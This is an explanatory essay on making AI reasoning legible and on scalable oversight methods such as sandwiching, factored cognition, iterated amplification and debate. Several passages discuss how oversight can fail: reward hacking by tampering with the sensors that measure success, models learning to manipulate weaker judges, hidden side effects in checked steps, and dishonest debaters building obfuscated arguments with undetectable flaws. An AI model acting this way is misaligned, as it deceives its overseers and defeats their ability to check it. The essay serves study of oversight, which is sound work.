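# Making AI reasoning legible to people, and whether AI can reason better than people

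## What legible reasoning is, and what it would mean to reason better than people

Legible reasoning is reasoning that its intended reader can follow and check. Legibility matters because AI systems now write out long arguments before answering, often on questions their users could not have answered alone. Those users then have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Most of these systems are language models, programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. They write by making that prediction repeatedly. Current models usually write a *chain of thought* before they answer. This is working text, sometimes thousands of words long, in which they try approaches, calculate and revisit mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow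 logically from each other. A chain of thought at least has that form as written.

Developers improve this working text by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that ended in correct answers. This is *outcome-based training*, because the reward depends only on the result, whereas *process-based training* rewards the individual steps. An outcome-based reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else can follow the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that rewarding only the final answer treats the reasoning as a by-product.

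### Readable, checkable, faithful

Reasoning is *readable* if a reader can understand each step and how it leads to the next. It is *checkable* if a reader weaker than the author can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. It is *faithful* if the written steps reflect what produced the answer. Reasoning can have any one of these properties without the others.

People can read every line of an argument without noticing an error, as an old schoolroom trick shows. It starts with two equal numbers, a = b. Multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab. Subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a and b are equal, 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. Anyone who remembers some algebra can read each step, but a hurried reader may well miss that cancelling (a − b) means dividing by zero. The same reader would probably find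 the error given ten minutes, so checkability depends on the reader and the reader's time as well as on the text. The absurd conclusion also helps, because it is a sign of an error that readers wouldn't have if a false argument led to a plausible conclusion.

A long proof in Lean, by contrast, can be checked by machine but is almost unreadable. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write proofs so exactly that a program can check every step. The program would reject a step that cancels (a − b) without a proof that a − b is not zero. But a Lean proof may run to thousands of lines that nobody has read, and a mathematician can be certain that the theorem holds without knowing why.

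Legible reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the answer was reached. A pupil who copies an answer from the back of the book and then writes a correct derivation has produced reasoning that is readable and checkable but unfaithful. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately accept this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, because they want a reader to be able to verify the solution however the model arrived at it. That seems right for an arithmetic problem. But somebody who wants to know whether a model intends to deceive its user would prefer a muddled chain of thought that was faithful to a polished one that wasn't. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation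 as a process of reasoning.

Even a careful reader of a model's chain of thought may not learn what its answer depended on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake in a geometry problem. The researchers restarted the model many times from points along its chain of thought and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first expression of doubt made no difference, but at the second the model found a sign error, and the proportion rose from about 52% to about 94%.

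Researchers use the word "legibility" for several of these things, as Roytburg and colleagues complain. Emmons and colleagues mean readability. They have an AI grader score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it, and they state that the score is "not a measure of the quality or correctness" of the reasoning, so the proof that 2 = 1 could get full marks. (They score separately whether the text contains all the steps that a reader needs, which they call coverage.) Kirchner and colleagues mean checkability, which they split into two conditions:

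- *Completeness*: the helpful model's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. If π(x) is the model's solution to problem x, and v is the checker's verdict from 0 to 1, then π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every x.
- *Soundness*: no model of the same family can fool the checker. If π′(x) is a wrong solution from any such model, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Neither people nor language models meet that standard on ordinary prose, so the team measures how often a checker accepts good solutions and how often it accepts misleading ones.

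Roytburg and colleagues test legibility another way, by showing a weaker model the opening part of a chain of thought and recording whether it can finish the problem. The choice of definition can change a model's rating considerably. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% on Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale but came eleventh out of twelve models on the weaker-model test. The two teams used different problems, and all five models that Emmons and colleagues graded scored above 97%, so their scale barely distinguishes between models. Still, calling a model's reasoning "legible" means little without saying who had to do what with it.

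Improving one property can also improve another. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for faithfulness also raised readability scores slightly.

### Three comparisons

"AI reasons better than people" compares AI working alone with people working alone. It is easy to confuse with the claims that people do better with AI than without it, and that people using AI do better than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor gets 60 diagnoses out of 100 right, an AI system gets 90, and the doctor using the AI gets 80. The AI does better than the doctor and helps the doctor a great deal, but patients would do best with the AI's diagnoses alone.

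Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name the two claims about help in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. *Human augmentation* means the person with AI outperforms the person alone. *Human-AI synergy*, a harder test, means the pair also outperforms the AI alone.

The invented doctor's case is close to the average experimental result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). They did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the evidence on synergy is much thinner than the evidence on augmentation, and it may come from unusual experiments. But a study can't show whether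 the human contributed anything unless it also tests the AI alone.

### Which people

Whether AI reasons better than people also depends on which people it is compared with, and under what conditions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested paid participants and a language model on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One, MMLU, contains school, university and professional exam questions. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story, though an ordinary reader needs 15 to 30.

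| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Weighted vote of four people, no help | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person using the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Published estimate: experts (MMLU), readers without the time limit (QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On the exam questions, the model scored higher than a single layperson, the same as four laypeople voting, and far below the estimate for specialists. On the stories, it did better than people in a hurry but worse than people who had time to read. These figures leave out two of the ten participants. Without any help, one of them scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, far above the model. Bowman and colleagues thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, and sensibly excluded them because the experiment needed people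 who knew less than the model. If they had been the only human participants, the same model would have looked clearly worse than people.

There is no agreed standard for which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that using the whole world's population makes "human-level" easier to reach, because it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, suggested comparing the AI with whomever one would realistically have asked. For a medical question, that is the family doctor rather than a neighbour or the leading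 specialist. This comparison suits a person deciding whether to use an AI system, but testing whether AI has passed the limits of human reasoning requires comparing it with the best people, given time and tools.

Comparisons between AI and people can be hard to interpret when the people use AI tools, because their scores no longer show what people can do alone. For one set of research tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the human experts had eight hours each and access to AI tools, which the paper acknowledges may have raised their scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how long the human participants had and what they could use. Few papers in other fields do so. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests of models that handle images and found that 49 gave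 a human result, and only one of those stated a time limit.

### Judging answers one could not have produced

All these comparisons assume that somebody can grade the answers. In Go, the rules determine who wins. Cotra observes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays better than any human, could therefore learn from wins and losses alone, even though strong players might not recognise its moves as good. Health advice has no comparable rules for deciding which answer is best. Cotra's example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that had been trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to imitate a random internet user. People who know less medicine than the model would need a way to get its best advice and to tell whether they had got it.

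The difficulty is greater in training than in use. If people reward the answers that look best to them, the model learns to produce answers that look good, which may not be good when the judges lack the expertise to tell. A commenter on Cotra's essay compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't fully understand the owner's goal. Even after centuries of practice, an owner who is also a lawyer still tends to get a better contract. One reason for hope is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A finished sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. Kirchner and colleagues call this the central hypothesis behind many of the proposed methods. Whether it holds for legal or medical arguments is an empirical question, because they have no rules that make every error visible,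 as sudoku does.

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Bowman and colleagues define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. An older definition, from 2016, is about how to train a model well when people can look at only a little of what it does. The two problems tend to occur together, since an AI system that writes more code than anyone can read also writes code that fewer people understand. Methods for either remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

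If nobody can tell whether an AI's answer is right, an experiment can't show whether the method of supervision worked. Cotra's solution was *sandwiching*, which means choosing a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, the experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then provide the standard for judging the attempt. Cotra suggested that people who cannot code might train a coding model, or that people who speak only English might train a translator into French, with each group trying to match what experts would have achieved.

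Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version, the experiment in the table above. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and published answer keys stood in for the experts. People using the model scored higher than either they or the model did alone, so here the pairing did produce synergy. They did this largely by asking about each answer option in a fresh conversation, looking for contradictions, and, on the stories, demanding quotations that they could find in the text. But they were overconfident on some MMLU questions. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. They also learned the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of a truly superior system could do.

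High accuracy in such a test does not prove that any supervision took place. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the AI says. Because current models mostly give correct answers to the questions in these tests, this judge would be very accurate without supervising the AI at all. The paper proposes measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. Let p be the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer after the AI argues for it, and q the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the AI argues for that instead. The score is log p − log q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, it is about 0.29. The judge who believes everything has p = q = 1 and scores zero.

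Researchers have since applied sandwiching to newer models, but less realistically. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts specify websites by answering a series of short multiple-choice questions, then measured the share of requirements in a detailed professional specification that the result met. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 36% using ordinary conversation to 55% using the questions, but with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 57% to 62%. In most of these tests, one language model played the non-expert and another did the marking, so the results are weaker evidence about human supervisors than the method's name suggests.

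The design also works only where experts are better than the model. That is already in doubt in parts of mathematics, where an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Cotra foresaw the difficulty and suggested giving experts and laypeople the same AI assistance, then checking whether the two groups train models that behave alike. If they do, the method no longer depends on what its users know. Both groups could still have missed the same error, so Cotra also suggested using hindsight, such as checking a model's stock picks a year later.

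### Four views

Researchers disagree about what to do when no expert can judge an AI system's answer. Some, following work that Paul Christiano began at OpenAI, want AI systems to build their answers from steps small enough for a person to check. Others favour debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* traces this idea to the same work. A third group wants developers to preserve the readability of the chains of thought that models already write, so that people can check them for mistakes and bad intentions. Opponents of all three approaches think that the best reasoning will not fit into a form people can read, and that insisting on such a form will make AI systems less capable or produce a simplified story in place of the real reasoning.

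## The view that reasoning should be built from steps a person can check

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve difficult problems by dividing them into many small tasks, each of which someone can finish without knowing the whole problem. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research group that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded. Paul Christiano proposed a way to train AI systems on the same principle. Both hoped that AI could answer questions too hard for any one person, using only kinds of reasoning that people can check.

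Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a branch of physics they have never heard of. They will probably fail, because they can't learn enough in that time. They could do far more if they could give up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back immediately. If each copy could call on another 100, and so on for three levels, a million copies would be working at the bottom level. Ought wanted to know which problems would still be out of reach.

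### One question as a tree

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses medical evidence as an example. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could ask whether each study concerns people like them, whether it is a randomised trial or pools several such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.

A fuller check would split those questions again. Suppose researchers gave 200 tired women either iron or dummy tablets for 12 weeks and concluded that iron reduces tiredness in women. The table starts with the question of whether the trial supports that conclusion and splits it into three, three times over.

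| Three questions | Nine questions | Twenty-seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Was the comparison fair? | Did chance alone decide who got iron? | How did the researchers assign the women? Could staff foresee the next assignment? Did anybody switch groups? |
| | Did the groups start out alike? | Were their ages similar? Their iron levels? Their tiredness scores? |
| | Did the groups stay comparable? | How many women left each group? Why did they leave? Did the analysis count them? |
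| Did the trial measure tiredness well? | Could the women tell which tablets they had? | Did the tablets look the same? Did iron cause noticeable side effects? Did the women guess their group correctly? |
| | Does the questionnaire measure tiredness? | What does it ask? Have earlier studies tested it? Do people score the same a week later? |
| | Did the researchers report what they planned to? | What main result did they plan to report? What did they report? Do the two match? |
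| Do the results justify the conclusion? | Could the difference be due to chance? | How big was the difference? How big is the margin of error? Does the margin include zero? |
| | Is the difference big enough to matter? | How long is the scale? What change do patients notice? Is the difference bigger than that? |
| | Does the conclusion fit the women studied? | Who took part? Whom does the conclusion cover? Are they the same sort of people? |

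The right-hand column holds 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 questions. Somebody with no medical training could answer most of them by finding a number or a sentence in the trial report. A few, such as how large a change patients notice, need research or judgement, so they would have to be split into further questions. Other people then use the answers, three at a time, to answer the nine questions, then the three, and finally the original one.

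That makes 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 40 pieces of work, or ten hours at 15 minutes each. A tree ten levels deep would have 59,049 questions at the bottom, and nobody could work through that many for every question they wanted to ask.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's method trains a model to give the tree's answer without anybody working through the whole tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it *iterated amplification*. It is a cycle:

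1. A person takes a question and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them, one after another, so that a later sub-question can make use of an earlier answer.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this combined answer when it sees only the original question.
5. The person and copies of the improved model move on to harder questions.

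In the paper's notation, H is the person, X is the model, and Amplifyᴴ(X) is the person working with several copies of the model. Training moves X towards Amplifyᴴ(X). But a better X also makes the team better, so the target improves too and stays ahead of the model.

Early in training the model's answers are useless, so with the iron trial, the person would have to answer the 27 questions unaided, and the model would learn to imitate those answers. The person could then answer the nine questions with the model's help, and the model would learn to answer those in one go. Two more rounds would reach the original question. For each training example, the person handles one question and three answers rather than the whole tree. According to OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training*, if the process works, it produces a fully automated system that can do highly composite tasks, despite starting with no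 direct training signal for them.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), an essay by Christiano, compares the cycle in iterated amplification to the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go. The program searched through possible continuations and found better moves than its neural network would have picked without searching. Training then taught the network to pick those moves without searching, which made the next search better. Unlike Go, iterated amplification has no external rules for judging an answer, so the person has to stay involved. The way they split questions and weigh the replies implicitly defines what counts as a good answer.

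Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 13 shuffles, one can ask where it is after six, ask where an item in that position goes after six more, and look up the last shuffle directly. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 outside examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

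These results show that the cycle can be stable, which was not obvious because the model learns from copies of itself. The paper acknowledges that they don't show that people can split real questions, since a fixed program did all the splitting.

The method also has a drawback for anyone who wants legible reasoning, because training discards the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to reach its answers in its own way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole, which they consider an advantage because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. A user who asked about the iron trial would get a verdict and no steps. They could ask the model the three sub-questions and check whether its answers fit the verdict, but this would test the model's consistency without showing how it reached the verdict.

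### The ideal version

Christiano calls the ideal version of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but Christiano introduced it in 2016 as the most precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude with unlimited help. He acknowledged that the definition had plenty of problems.

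HCH helps to separate two ways the method could fail. The endless tree of Hughs might give a bad answer, because some questions can't be broken into smaller ones or because mistakes spread. Or the tree might give a good answer that no trained model reproduces.

### Why Ought preferred to supervise the process

Ought summed up its position as "supervise process, not outcomes". It meant that people should be able to trust a system before seeing any results, because they understand what each part does and how the parts fit together. This is broader than rewarding individual steps. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though they could not learn from watching hundreds of similar telescopes unfold in space.

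Outcome-based training would reward an AI system that advises a business for advice that turned out to be profitable. Process-based training would have the system imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, had judged to be good before their results were known.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring the process. First, many important outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, arrive too late to learn from. Developers can easily measure whether a video kept somebody watching, so training on outcomes will tend to make AI better at holding people's attention than at helping them plan. Second, training on outcomes invites reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. A capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the sensors or institutions that measure its success than to succeed. Stuhlmüller argued in 2018 that a system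 built from steps people had endorsed could cause harm only through a series of those steps. He thought this was far from a guarantee, but a much better place to start.

The supervisor's approval is also a score, and a model can raise it with steps that only look right, which weakens the argument about reward hacking. Supervising the process is safer only if the steps are small enough, and the supervisor good enough, that the supervisor rarely approves a wrong step.

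Ought also conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on the final result had replaced earlier systems made of understandable parts. Almost any system will score better on a measure if training adjusts all its parts together to raise that score, but the parts then lose their original meanings. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Because training adjusted that component only to help the program win, it need not represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

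A method that costs more or performs worse will struggle to find users, however safe it is. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore judged iterated amplification and the other proposals on competitiveness as well as safety. Ought thought people would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the world, even if some outcome-based training remained. Developers have since relied heavily on outcome-based training.

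The idea has survived among safety researchers. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed *process-based supervision* as one of the measures for aligning advanced AI on a short timetable, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that he took it mainly from Christiano. It is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The system learns only from an overseer's approval of its current step, but the overseer considers where that step will lead when giving approval.

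### The premises and Yudkowsky's objections

The case for training AI in this way rests on four premises:

1. People with AI assistance can split hard questions into easier ones.
2. Somebody can judge each small step correctly.
3. Correct steps combine into a correct answer.
4. A model trained on the combined answers will be as trustworthy as they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to all of these in 2018. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* includes his objections and Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky mainly questioned whether the resulting system would share its makers' aims, but most of his objections apply equally to whether its answers would be right. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate, but he disagreed about how hard they would be to overcome and thought rival approaches faced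 most of them too.

Splitting questions among copies of a model only has to improve the answers a little to be useful. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something better to learn from. Human organisations often do better than individuals despite office politics, which copies of a single model would not have.

Yudkowsky doubted that shallow contributions could add up to deep ones. He imagined agents that run for one day each, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. They might do it by mechanically operating some larger program, but then none of them would understand what the program was doing. (Skills that people can't put into words would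 presumably be harder still to divide.)

Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and that experiments on simpler tasks could settle the question. Ought later ran some. Christiano agreed that amplification can never do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. If he is wrong and the answers stop improving after a few levels, the model will have no better answers to learn from in further rounds of training.

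Small steps are easier to judge than large ones, but a judge who can confirm that a step does what it should may not be able to tell whether it also does something else. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and confirm that it works, but it might also be using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano wanted the overseer to have some access to the model's internal workings and to be more capable than the model, which is possible if the overseer is a person with several copies of it. He thought this was a hard problem but saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism. Yudkowsky also expected that a system trained to win the approval of much less clever judges would learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that amplification works only if each round adds ability without adding pressure that leads to manipulation.

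Correct steps guarantee a correct answer in a formal proof, but not in the iron tree. Every answer in the tree could be correct and the verdict still wrong, because none of the 40 questions is about whether the researchers invented their data. Rare mistakes can also add up. If people get each question right 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any one mistake makes the verdict wrong, then the verdict will be right only about 67% of the time. A real tree could do better, since people can ask a question twice or notice answers that don't fit together.

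Yudkowsky worried that purposes would get lost in the same way. Christiano had described a system of people who live for a single day and pass questions to each other, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who converses in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. If good people operate the parts of a computer by hand and none of them knows what the program is for, their goodness has no effect on what it does.

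Christiano answered that he was not relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, particular optimisation pressures make systems go wrong, so the task is to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them without creating new ones. This answer describes what a good way of combining agents would achieve, but doesn't supply one. Christiano evidently took such worries seriously. *Prize for probable problems* records that when he offered prizes for objections to his approach in 2018, he gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for a discussion of how difficult it would be to learn *corrigibility*, a readiness to accept correction, in small pieces.

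Even if the person and the copies produce good answers, the next model still has to learn from them. A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making this training step safe was the hardest part of the approach. For Yudkowsky, the scheme's appeal was that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But he thought it was harder to imitate someone perfectly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the 19th-century Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from his. An imitation that is only good enough to fool observers may differ from the original in any way they fail to notice.

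Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he had never counted on it. He was counting on the stronger overseer to recognise bad behaviour, and on separate methods to find situations where a model was likely to behave badly. He wrote that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

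## The view that AI systems should argue and a person should judge

Debate lets a person check a large tree of questions by looking at only one question at the bottom. Two AI systems that disagree about the main question follow their disagreement down the tree, one level at a time, until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge. If the system that tells the truth usually wins, training systems to win should make them truthful.

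Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides who said "the most useful true thing".
5. One system's win is the other's loss.

In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she loses, even though neither has mentioned Bali's beaches or how pleasant Alaska is in summer. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because that concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

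In a debate about the iron trial, Bob might say that the comparison was unfair because the analysis left out women who dropped out. Alice says it counted them, and the judge checks the trial report. The judge learns nothing directly about the other 26 questions at the bottom of the tree, and has to assume that Bob would have raised one of those instead if it had given him a better chance of winning.

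Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which side to argue, and both can choose the truth. They can also say that a question is too hard to answer, and the judge should reward them if they can justify that claim. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, so a short exchange can replace a long argument.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope that honesty will be each debater's best strategy and that ordinary training methods will find it. They also hope that the resulting systems will be about as capable as any others, because debate doesn't restrict how a system works internally.

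Their only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of language. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a judge, a small image-recognition program that couldn't see the rest of the image. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, even though it had to beat all nine wrong digits to win. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit in advance, so early commitment seems to help the honest side. The result is weak evidence about debates in words, because the programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't make up false ones.

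### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues supported their idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that has to work quickly, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The longer the debate, the more kinds of question such a judge can settle.

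| What the debaters may say | What the judge can settle | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Questions the judge can answer alone | Is this number prime? | P |
| One statement by Alice | Questions whose answers the judge can check | Does this giant sudoku have a solution? | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Whether a proposal survives every reply | Is there a move that no single reply defeats? | Σ₂P |
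| More statements for longer questions | Whether Alice can win a long exchange | Can Black win this game of Go within a set number of turns? | PSPACE |

In symbols, Alice can win a debate about question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement (x₂), and so on, until the judge H accepts. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe.

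Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks only that her two numbers add up to 26. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100, Bob picks the second half, which contains only 10. She has to split that half in the same way, and after seven splits she is left claiming that a single number, perhaps 99, is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by three. Counting all the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ one by one is impossible, but a debate about how many there are would take only about 333 splits.

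But Bob has to know which half contains the false number, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem allows this because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. It gave them hope that the abilities of AI systems, rather than those of their supervisors, would limit what people could safely learn from the systems.

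A human judge also has to understand the disputed point. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might eventually agree that A is the B of C, that there is only one C, and that nothing has more than one B. If one debater, Alice, still denies that there is only one A, the judge can see that she is wrong without knowing what the letters stand for, so the debate would let the judge check a proof they could not read.

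### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal mistake that neither side can find.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows the primes, but quick tests show that the number is not prime. A liar could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X (apart from itself). One of those two statements must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one, for any X, could soon work out the factors, which nobody can do. So both debaters know the argument is wrong, but neither can show where.

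The trick works in other subjects too. To defend a false claim F, the liar chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that if A is true then so is F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The liar can then split each claim the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true. An honest opponent can say only that any given claim has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

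A judge could ignore obfuscated arguments if honest ones looked different. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any of their many steps could ruin them. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the answer to side with the honest debater on a small point, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

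Part of the difficulty is that experts know things they can't prove to a layperson step by step. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels messy. Barnes and Christiano thought experts could justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they could demonstrate to a layperson with 90% confidence in a reasonable time.

They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would reveal any mistake that matters. The argument must be either short or robust enough that only a large number of mistakes could overturn it. This rules out most of PSPACE. Barnes added that iterated amplification has the same weakness. Somebody might split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and people couldn't always detect this without going through the whole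 tree of subquestions.

### Changing the rules

One remedy is to make Alice write out her entire argument, as in *doubly-efficient debate*, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob can go through the written argument in about the time it took to produce, so he can check every step for mistakes. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

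The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a written plan, which includes leaving out studies with clear flaws. For each study she leaves out, she must estimate the probability that a person would agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of people judge that one study. Alice wins the debate if the share who agree that it is flawed is close enough to her estimate, and otherwise Bob wins. If a small shift in people's judgements can shift the review's conclusion by up to K times as much, the number of people needed grows with K².

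For this remedy to work, Alice must be able to write out an argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own calculation is short. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

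*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single path through the tree, but allows Bob to admit that he doesn't know where the mistake is. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and her gain is proportional to the size of his error.

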